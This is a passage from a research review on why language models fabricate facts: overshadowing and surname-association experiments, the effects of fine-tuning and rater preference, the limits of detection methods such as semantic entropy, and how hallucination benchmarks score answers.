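RR is how often the model gives the common answer where it is correct, and HR is how often it gives the same answer where the rarer one is correct. R is HR divided by RR, which allows for models that haven't learned even the common answer. Suppose a model answers "Dubai" to 90 of 100 questions about Dubai events and to 45 of 100 questions about Istanbul events. Then R = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. If R is 1, the details that distinguish the events have no effect on how often the model answers "Dubai".

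HR counts only the wrong answer that the experimenters chose beforehand. If the model answers "Paris" for an Istanbul event, HR doesn't rise. R therefore measures how strongly errors concentrate on a typical answer, unlike an ordinary error rate.

In the 2024 study, the researchers fine-tuned several existing models (trained them further) on invented facts. On questions about places, Llama 2 7B had an R of 51% when the common set was 10 times the size of the rarer one, and 74% when it was 100 times the size.

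### The log-linear law

The 2025 study relates R to three quantities. P is the number of common statements divided by the number of rarer ones. S is the model's size. L, the relative length, compares the whole question with the part that distinguishes the two sets:

L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens

The researchers count "singer" as the one distinguishing token in "A famous singer in North Korea is" and the other six as shared, so L is 7. The model in their example named Kim Jong Un, who is not a singer.

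To control all three quantities, they trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. The sequences meant nothing, so general knowledge could neither help nor mislead the models. P ranged from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and the models from 160 million to 13 billion weights. The results approximately followed

R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

R(L) = β log(L / L₀)

R(S) = γ log(S / S₀)

where α, β, γ, P₀, L₀ and S₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P adds the same amount to R. If R rises from 0.4 to 0.5 as P goes from 10 to 20, it should reach 0.6 at 40. The rise has to stop eventually, and in the 2024 study's version of this test, Llama 2 had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100.

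The researchers then used the fitted formulas to predict R for models fine-tuned on meaningful questions, with an average error of 8.0% of the true rate. The 2024 results fit less well. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, R on questions about places rose by 12 points when P doubled from 25 to 50, and by 24 points when P doubled again to 100.

A bigger problem is that the rarer fact was extremely rare. In the data sets that Zhang, Li and colleagues describe, a ratio of 100 to 1 meant 100 statements against one. They argue that overshadowing can also affect well-covered facts that compete with even better-covered ones. Testing this would require comparing 100 statements against 1 with, say, 10,000 against 100. If R stayed the same, the ratio would explain the overshadowing. If R fell sharply, the main cause would be that the models had seen the rarer fact too few times.

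There is some evidence that the models had at least partly learned the rarer facts. The researchers hid the distinguishing words of a question X to make a shortened version X′, then scored each possible next token y by

log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

This method favours tokens that the distinguishing words make more likely. Without further training, it raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on questions about time from 41.4% to 65.0%. The model must therefore have been able to produce some right answers that it didn't normally give.

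### Overshadowing in real training text

The random sequences totaled at most 19.6 million tokens, while ordinary models train on trillions. To look for the effect in ordinary text, the researchers used OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers also published its training corpus, Dolma. They asked the model for people who met two conditions and counted how often the relevant combinations appeared in Dolma.

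When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo named Fei-Fei Li but also two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it answered "Albert Einstein". In all five published examples, the combination the model seemed to follow was more common in Dolma than the one in the question.

These examples illustrate overshadowing but don't test the law. The ratio was about 1.6 to 1 for the Einstein question and 431 mentions to none for the AI scientists, and the model failed on both. Without questions that the model answered correctly, we can't tell whether a higher ratio made failure more likely.

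### What does a surname predict?

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people so that they could control what was typical. Each person had a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. The researchers linked each surname to particular attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace.

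A number ρ, between 0 and 1, set the strength of the link. With probability ρ, a person received the attribute linked to their surname, and otherwise one drawn at random. If there are k possible values, the chance that a person has the linked one is

ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

With 100 possible cities, that chance is 1% when ρ is 0 and 90.1% when ρ is 0.9.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 of these people, with 50 wordings for each person, and then on questions and answers covering half of them. When asked about people who weren't in the training data, the models gave the attribute linked to the surname more often as ρ increased. The same happened with SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights, after further training on a mixture of the biographies and ordinary web text.

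This is better evidence that fabrications tend to be the typical answer than the results for invented landmarks and companies. The researchers knew the models had no fact to report, and had themselves chosen which answer would be typical. The models can't have copied the mistake from a false statement about the same person, because the training biographies never mentioned that person.

The guess is also sensible, though the model is wrong to state it as a fact. With ρ at 0.9, a new person invented by the same rule would have the linked attribute about nine times out of ten.

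### Why the errors were hard to detect

Wang and colleagues tested several ways of detecting fabrications. Some use the probabilities that the model gives to its words, assuming the model is less certain when it makes something up. Others look for signs of fabrication in the model's internal vectors. For the models trained from scratch, the researchers took 2,000 people from the training data and invented a counterpart for each by changing the middle name. They asked the models where the people in both groups were born.

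The detectors got worse as ρ increased, and at 0.9 most of them were unreliable. The surname was good evidence of a person's birthplace, so the models could be confident about it whether or not the person appeared in their training data.

A theorem in the study establishes the same point for a simpler kind of model. If 99% of the cases in a region are labelled +1 and 1% are labelled −1, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Under the theorem's assumptions, a model that generalises well will predict close to 0.98 throughout the region, including for cases that weren't in its training data. A detector that accepts every prediction above 0.9 will therefore accept the predictions for these new cases too. A model that only memorised its training cases would be easy to check, but it couldn't generalise.

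Wang and colleagues also tried training models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people. As ρ increased, the models declined fewer of these questions and answered fewer questions about familiar people correctly. This happened at every model size they tested, from about 100 million to 1 billion weights.

But nearly all the lost accuracy came from models declining questions they should have answered. They hardly ever gave a wrong answer about someone they knew. In this experiment, the typical answer filled gaps in what the models knew without replacing facts they had learned.

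The researchers looked for a similar effect in larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, using SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. For each question, they took the model's most frequent answer in ten attempts, then measured how closely Wikipedia associates it with the names and terms in the question:

J = articles mentioning both / articles mentioning either

Where this overlap was higher, models rated their confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. This alone is weak evidence about fabrication, because correct answers also tend to appear alongside the subject of the question, and the averages seem to include correct answers. But in two smaller open models, detectors became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as the overlap rose.

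In one case, the model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the association was 0.0785, about eight times the overlap with the academy. The model's answer is a good example of a typical one, though this is only one case.

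### Fine-tuning can set a default answer

The explanations so far concern what a model learns about the world. Later training also shapes how it answers questions about unfamiliar things. In an early account, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can't learn much from a fine-tuning example about something unfamiliar, except what kind of answer such examples usually have. It then gives that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

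To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

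Rewards could change the default too. One version gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or declining to answer. A blind guess among four options is then worth, on average,

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

This beats −3, and the model learned to guess. When declining cost nothing, it learned to decline unfamiliar questions.

These experiments used one small model from 2023, and Kang and colleagues left open what happens when a question is only partly familiar. The surname experiment has since given part of the answer. A name that is new to the model can contain a familiar surname, and training the model to answer "I don't know" worked less reliably when the surname had stronger associations.

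Later training can also leave a model making the same choice repeatedly when many would be acceptable. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models picked the same option more than 94% of the time on prompts that called for an even spread of choices.

### Raters prefer typical text

Developers also train models on ratings of their responses. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters favour familiar-sounding text, and that this pushes models towards answers that were already probable. This is a different group from the one that studied overshadowing.

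In one study of 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The measure of typicality was the probability that a base model (one without assistant training) gave to a response's words. A response's odds of being rated more helpful rose by 42% or 47%, depending on the base model, for an increase in typicality of one standard deviation.

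In four other data sets, the preferred response was also the more typical one in about 52–62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because better responses may simply be more typical, and in one of the data sets GPT-4, not people, rated the responses.

The effect on the model can be calculated. Let p₀(y) be the probability of response y before this training, q(y) its real quality, and α the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Training balances the rewards against staying close to the original model, and β sets how strongly it holds the model back. The best solution is

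p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^g × exp(q(y) / β), where g = 1 + α / β

If several answers seem equally good to the raters, only the first factor distinguishes them. Suppose a model without a stored birthplace for an engraver starts with these probabilities:

| Answer | Before | g = 2 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| Porto | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| Braga | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| Faro | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

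Lisbon was already the model's most common fabrication, and training makes it more common. Most fabrications are now Lisbon, when they would otherwise have been spread across four cities.

This assumes that the raters can't tell which city is right. If they look it up, the wrong answers lose quality points, which can outweigh the preference. The study also measured whether whole responses used typical wording, so it doesn't show that raters prefer "Lisbon" to "Porto". A closer example is a request to name a US state. All 50 states are correct answers, but when asked directly, models kept repeating a few, such as California and Texas.

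Other work also links preference training to less varied answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which ordinary fine-tuning preserved variety but preference training reduced it. After preference training, 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, produced answers with only one meaning. Some of those repeated answers may have been correct, so the figure isn't a rate of typical fabrications. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that ordinary fine-tuning can make answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

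### Do larger models make more typical errors?

According to the overshadowing law, R rises with model size. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of P. Models from different families differ in more than size, so the fairest comparison is within one family. In the 2024 study's tests on random sequences, the average R for the Pythia models was 77.3% at 160 million weights and 82.1% at 2.8 billion. The three sizes in between had nearly the same average R as each other. But at a ratio of 100 to 1, the smallest model had a higher R than the largest.

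In normal use, larger models also get more facts right. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall improves with model size and with how common a topic is. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), models with 8 to 32 billion weights misidentified the subject in 54.75% of responses, compared with 11.91% for larger commercial models. Errors about details fell much less.

Model size seems to help least when the false answer looks plausible. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave models programming requests that could not be fulfilled. When a request was impossible in theory, models with up to 7 billion weights fabricated 84% of the time, and those with at least 80 billion did so 32% of the time. When a request involved something that sounded real but didn't exist, such as an invented software package, the rates for the same two groups were closer, at 88% and 61%. Two OpenAI models that differ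 mainly in size had nearly the same fabrication rate on these plausible requests, 79% for the smaller and 80% for the larger.

A larger model can therefore fabricate less while a larger share of its fabrications are typical. Suppose a small model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and gives the typical answer in 160 of those cases, while a larger model gets 100 wrong and gives the typical answer in 70. The typical share rises from 40% to 70%, but the number of typical errors falls by more than half. The studies of recent models don't report that share, so they can't show whether it rises with model size.

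### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations often predict the same wrong answer, but their predictions can differ. Suppose a user asks where an obscure Portuguese engraver was born. Most Portuguese engravers in the training text come from Lisbon, but nearly everyone with this engraver's surname comes from Faro.

| Explanation | Expected answer | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Lisbon | Training text with more engravers from other cities |
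| Association | Faro | A surname linked to another city |
| Fine-tuning default | "I don't know", or the same kind of guess for any unfamiliar engraver | Different answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning questions |
| Raters' preference | Whichever city the model already favoured, but more consistently | Removing the preference training |

The surname experiment supports association, since the models' guesses followed the surname. The overshadowing experiments can't separate association from frequency. In the set with five Dubai events and one Istanbul event, "Dubai" is both the most frequent answer and the one that goes with the question's wording five times out of six. The theorem behind TrapQA includes both influences.

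Raters' preference could work alongside any of the other causes. If the surname makes Faro slightly more probable than Lisbon, preference training would make the model answer "Faro" more often, even though Lisbon is the more common birthplace. An engraver whose surname suggested Lisbon would be a much less informative test, because frequency and association would then predict the same answer.

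## Which fabrications change from one try to the next, and which repeat?

Fabrications about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, tend to change each time someone repeats the question. Other fabrications stay the same, so methods that look for disagreement between answers miss them. A model can repeat a wrong answer that isn't the typical one, so repetition alone doesn't show that fabrications cluster on the typical answer.

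### Facts that follow no pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January as one person's birthday, which is actually in autumn. The paper treats birthdays as arbitrary facts, meaning that any date is equally likely to be correct and one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. A model that hasn't learned the date can do no better than give all 365 dates the same probability. No date is more typical than the others, so a schema wouldn't favour any of them.

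The study also works out how often a model will have to guess, using an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays people mention will be ones the model has never seen. It has to guess these, and each guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. In the study's theorem, with near certainty,

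error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training facts that appear once, E is the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, E at 364 and N at one billion, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so the error rate is at least 19% minus δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it matches that text very poorly, so its δ is large and the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem therefore applies mainly to base models, which later training can teach to decline to answer.

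The theorem sets a minimum error rate but doesn't determine which errors a model makes. A model that answered "1 January" for every unfamiliar person would be wrong about as often as one that picked dates at random. But it would be badly calibrated, because it would assign nearly all its probability to an answer that is right once in 365 times. So the scatter comes from calibration, which assistant training can weaken. The study reprints a comparison in which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

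When the facts follow a pattern, even a well-calibrated model will favour one answer. If 40% of Portuguese engravers come from Lisbon, it should answer "Lisbon" in about four out of ten tries.

A single reply can mix the two kinds of fact. When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong, and three wrong years. Two of the chatbots also named Harvard or MIT as the university instead of Carnegie Mellon. Nobody could have predicted the titles, but someone guessing at the university might well have named Harvard or MIT.

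### Measuring how much the answers vary

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned the variation between answers into a test for errors. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. Another language model makes these judgements.
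3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is low when most answers fall into one group and high when they are spread over many.

In the simplest version, pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a model gives ten different wrong dates, each group has a share of 0.1, and the entropy is −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 2.30. If it gives the same wrong name nine times and another name once, the entropy is

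−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33

Distrusting every answer with an entropy above 1 will catch the dates but miss the wrong name. Nine correct names and one wrong one would also score 0.33, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

The grouping can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put the two in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

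Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. For example, one model given identical prompts sometimes named the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. They say the method doesn't help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite, an error that no rewording of the question corrects.

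Researchers usually measure how well such a method works by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 2.30 and 0.33, and two right answers have entropies of 0.50 and 0. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

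Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, so many of the errors these 2023 models made must have changed between tries.

### Errors that survive every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that repeat. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer, even if worded differently. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

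Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent errors. That drop is almost guaranteed, since the researchers selected the self-consistent errors for having no variation. Other methods also got worse, which is more informative. A classifier trained on the model's internal vectors scored 0.86–0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent ones.

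How many errors repeat depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At temperature 1, the model samples tokens according to its own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and at 0 the model always chooses it, so practically every error repeats. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 80% and the right answer 20%. At temperature 1, the wrong answer will fill all 15 samples about 4% of the time. At 0.5, the setting Tan and colleagues used, the wrong answer's probability rises to 94%, and it will fill all 15 samples about 40% of the time. Many of their self-consistent errors may therefore be ones where the model still gave the right answer a substantial probability.

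*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that, across nine Qwen and Llama models, the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 in 16–47% of the cases where the model gave a wrong one. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave the same wrong answer in all ten runs for about 12% of its errors on one set of questions.

An error that repeats when the same question is asked again can still disappear when the question is reworded. Kim and colleagues tried 30 paraphrases of each question and found that about ten were enough to show whether any wording would produce the right answer. Among questions that had at least one successful paraphrase, the median question was answered correctly on 17% of its paraphrases by a Gemma model and 13% by a Llama model. Someone who rewords such a question once or twice will therefore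 usually get another wrong answer.

### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model may repeat an error because it has learned a falsehood. To exclude such cases, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked each question again after one of two introductions. In the first, a child asks for help with a school project. The second, which contains spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test.

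The researchers measured the model's certainty in its wrong answers by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy. They set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain.

Training Mistral as an assistant raised the first-token probabilities of its errors. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the assistant version, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9. At temperature 1, a token with a probability of 0.9 begins about nine answers out of ten, so these errors would mostly repeat.

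Some of the published examples look like typical answers. When asked who wrote the song "The Climb", one model had named the songwriter, Jessi Alexander, but after the child's introduction it named Miley Cyrus, who made the song famous. Another model named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, with a probability of 0.99.

Other examples aren't errors. The study counts "species richness" as a wrong name for the number of species in an area, although that is the standard term. It also counts Molly Parker as a wrong answer to who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, although she played that role in the 2018 remake. High certainty is justified for answers like these. The researchers removed many doubtful cases with automatic checks, but these two are among the six examples they chose to print. The true share of confident errors is therefore probably lower than they report.

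In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with more natural prompts, including some that only asked for accurate answers. Three small open models got about 4–14% of the questions wrong despite passing the six-answer test. Between 9% and 43% of these errors were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty.

The researchers also checked whether the six-answer test identifies what a model knows. They adjusted the models' internal vectors in a direction associated with correct answers, which adds no new facts. This corrected 13–21% of errors on questions that had passed the test, but only 5–7% on questions the model had never answered correctly.

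In one case, Mistral 7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean. When the prompt asked for replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision", it placed the trench in the Pacific, where most of the world's deep trenches are.

### Do the same questions go wrong again?

Both studies also tested whether confident errors were just noise. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* took every question with a confident error under either introduction and calculated what share had one under both. When confidence was measured by first-token probability, this overlap was 18–36%, compared with 3–13% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. In *HACK*, with prompts in seven styles and questions from one data set, the overlap was 26–41%, compared with 5–14% for random sets.

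The random sets make the difference look larger than it is, because the models' least certain errors also recur across prompts. In an appendix, Simhi and colleagues ran the same comparison on these errors and found that they overlapped by 10–29%. Confident errors overlapped by only 3–10 percentage points more than this in the three base models, and by 9–22 points more in the assistant versions.

These figures also count a question as a recurrence when the model gives a different wrong answer each time. For example, a model might confidently place the Java Trench in the Pacific under one prompt and in the Atlantic under another. The overlap therefore shows that some questions are persistently hard for a model, but not that it keeps giving the same wrong answer.

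### Detecting errors on TrapQA

The TrapQA questions, with their tempting second scientist, caused errors even when models knew the decisive facts. The researchers in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore tested whether existing methods could detect such errors in the answers of Llama 3.1 8B. These are the AUROC scores:

| Method | All questions | Questions where the model knew both facts |
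|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SelfCheckGPT, another comparison of repeated answers | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| Three classifiers using internal vectors | 0.569–0.657 | 0.573–0.730 |
| One-sided check against the scientists' profiles | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| Check that contrasts the two scientists' profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

Semantic entropy detected the errors barely better than chance. The contrasting check was nearly perfect, but it had the scientists' full profiles, which contain the answer. According to the study, this should not be treated as a fair comparison. The result still shows that the errors are easy to find with a reliable source. Similarly, the models stopped making them when the profiles were in the prompt.

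An AUROC near 0.5 means that the wrong answers varied about as much as the right ones. That could happen if the model repeated its answers, right or wrong, or if its answers varied on everything. The researchers report that the errors were often confident, which favours repetition. The two-option format also matters, because it means semantic entropy can hardly exceed ln 2, or 0.69. The reason detection failed is clearer in the surname experiment, where the answers were open, because the surname made the models confident about strangers.

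### Repeated errors and typical errors

Suppose an experimenter asks about 20 engravers ten times each. None of them was born in Lisbon, and the model doesn't know any of their birthplaces. It could behave in at least four ways:

| Answers | Semantic entropy for each engraver | Share of all answers that are "Lisbon" |
|---|---|---|
| "Lisbon" every time | 0 | 100% |
| One town ten times for each engraver, but a different town for each | 0 | 5% at most |
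| "Lisbon" four times and six other towns once each | 1.75 | 40% |
| Ten different towns for each engraver | 2.30 | 10% at most |

Semantic entropy can't distinguish the first two rows, although only the first shows clustering on the typical answer. In the third row, "Lisbon" is the most common answer for every engraver, and an experimenter could have predicted it. But the answers vary enough for semantic entropy to flag them, so typical errors like these are easy to catch by asking again.

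Preference training could move a model from the third kind of behaviour towards the first. In the earlier example with four cities, the strongest preference for typical text raised Lisbon's probability from 40% to 79% and lowered the entropy of the four probabilities from 1.28 to 0.60. The model therefore looks more certain, although the training added no information about the engraver.

If an error comes from a general pattern in the training text, models trained on similar text should share it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But the Llama model is five times as large and probably knew many of the answers, so the figure understates how often the two would agree when both were wrong.

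In *HACK*, the questions that pairs of models got wrong despite knowing the answer overlapped by 9–16%. That is low, though higher than chance. If two models each missed 10% of the questions independently, the overlap would be about 5%.

On multiple-choice tests, though, different models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial agreement on wrong answers, especially between more accurate models.

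A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and its author may have written one of them to be tempting. Models can also share a tendency to choose a particular position, such as the first option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for such tendencies when comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude models, but one of its comparisons had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, too few for a statistically significant result.

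With open answers, models have far more room to differ. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, in which 16 models invented 205,474 different software package names. 81% of the names came from only one model. This figure counts a name that appeared once the same as one that appeared a thousand times, so it could hide a small group of names that were invented often.

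Agreement between models still wouldn't settle the matter, because they may all have been trained on the same false statement. A better test would compare wrong answers across many subjects, with the typical answer written down beforehand. For the Java Trench, an experimenter could also ask about the Puerto Rico and South Sandwich trenches, which are in the Atlantic, and about several trenches in the Pacific. If a model often places the Atlantic trenches in the Pacific but seldom places a Pacific trench elsewhere, its errors follow the pattern, even if they change from one try to the next. If it misplaces only the Java Trench, the error is specific to that trench, however many times the model repeats it.

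## What do hallucination benchmarks leave unmeasured?

Most hallucination benchmarks measure how often a model is wrong, but not whether its wrong answers were predictable. The closest thing to a lure test is POPE, introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which asks models about objects that are missing from a picture and compares more tempting false answers with less tempting ones. None of the main text benchmarks includes a similar comparison in its score.

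### Two models with the same error rate

Suppose two models name the birthplaces of 100 Portuguese engravers, 40 of whom came from Lisbon, and each model gets 20 wrong. The first model answers "Lisbon" every time it is wrong. The second has the same error rate for engravers from Lisbon as for the others, and each of its wrong answers is a different small town.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
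| Errors overall | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Errors about engravers from Lisbon | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Errors about engravers from elsewhere | 20 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| "Lisbon" answers that are wrong | 20 of 60 | 0 of 32 |
| Other answers that are wrong | 0 of 40 | 20 of 68 |

A museum in Porto with few engravers from Lisbon would get fewer errors from the second model, but the first model's errors would be easier to find because staff would only have to check the answers that name Lisbon. Knowing that both models have a 20% error rate doesn't help the museum choose between them or decide which answers to check.

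### How text benchmarks choose questions and score answers

TruthfulQA uses 817 questions, many about myths and misconceptions, to test whether models repeat falsehoods that people believe. This is a different source of error from filling a gap in knowledge. TruthfulQA also tested paraphrases and matched controls, which changed a few words in some questions, but the usual score leaves both out.

HaluEval mainly tests whether a model can recognise false answers. ChatGPT wrote false answers to 10,000 questions, and the model under test judges whether a given answer is false. The result doesn't show which false answers the model would give by itself.

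FActScore covers longer text, such as biographies. A program splits the text into short claims and checks each against Wikipedia, and the score is the share that Wikipedia supports. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, point out that a model can raise this kind of score by making fewer and less informative claims.

SimpleQA asks for short facts with one indisputable answer. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1%. About 3% of the questions contain errors, so a model with search can hardly do better. Google researchers later corrected answers and removed redundant questions to make SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions meant for testing models without access to outside sources.

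AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is also closed-book, but it penalises wrong guesses. For the first version, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, had an automated agent write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They used models from many companies to check that the questions were hard enough. The prompt instructs a model to answer only if it is confident, and a grading model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four groups, then

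net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and 79% of answers correct. The gap between those figures means it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

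Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is next at 8%. A small model can do well on this measure by declining almost every question. A model's score can also improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5, which newer models have since replaced, scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%.

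Neither measure depends on which wrong answer a model gives. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 28.0 counts as incorrect, as would an answer of 3, although 28.0 is a much more plausible mistake. Artificial Analysis also asks each question only once. Jackson and colleagues justify this by showing that a model's score hardly changes over ten repetitions, but the score can stay the same while many individual answers change.

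HalluHard, Fan and colleagues' benchmark, consists of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Outside programming, an automated judge looks up the sources a model cites and checks whether they exist and support its claims. Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, did best of the models they tested, with a hallucination rate of 30.2% with web search and 60.0% without it.

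In one example, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA but falsely claimed that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's questions had to have answers that don't change over time. People may typically describe sets of questions the way the model did, but HalluHard counts the claim like any other false claim.

This is how the designs compare:

| Benchmark | Records which wrong answer the model gave | Varies how tempting it is | Has matched controls | Varies the wording |
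|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Partly, from a list of known false answers | No | In the original study only | In the original study only |
| HaluEval | No, the false answer is supplied | No | No | No |
| FActScore | Lists false claims | No | No | No |
| SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | Not in the score | No | No | No |
| AA-Omniscience | Not in the score | No | No | No |
| HalluHard | Lists false claims | No | Partly, in a side experiment | No |
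| POPE | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

### Hard questions and tempting questions

A question that models often get wrong doesn't necessarily draw them to a particular wrong answer. For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) collected 1,500 questions in Arabic, removed unsuitable ones, and tested the rest on several models. They kept the questions that most often led to errors and added some untested ones, for a total of 827. Some reflect common false beliefs, but others have no answer or concern rare facts, which a model may get wrong without being drawn to any particular answer.

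The side experiment in HalluHard comes closer to a controlled comparison. Fan and colleagues used the same templates to ask about obscure artworks and research papers and about invented ones. Models fabricated more often about the real items and were more likely to decline questions about the invented ones. The researchers suggest that models have seen traces of the obscure items in training, which encourages them to guess. If so, tests that use only invented items, like the questions about Tedoso Hall, may underestimate how often models fabricate facts about obscure real ones. However, the experiment did not vary how tempting a false answer was.

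*HalluWorld* (2026) controls conditions more tightly by placing models in grid puzzles, chess games and computer terminals whose contents the experimenters know completely. Leading models were almost perfect at reporting what they observed directly, but made mistakes about earlier observations and what would happen next. These errors concern information the models encountered during the test, so they don't show how models fill gaps in what they learned in training.

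### Absent objects in pictures

POPE asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are in the picture. The experimenters choose the absent objects in three ways:

- **Random:** any object that isn't in the picture.
- **Popular:** the objects that appear most often in the whole collection of pictures.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear together with the ones in the picture.

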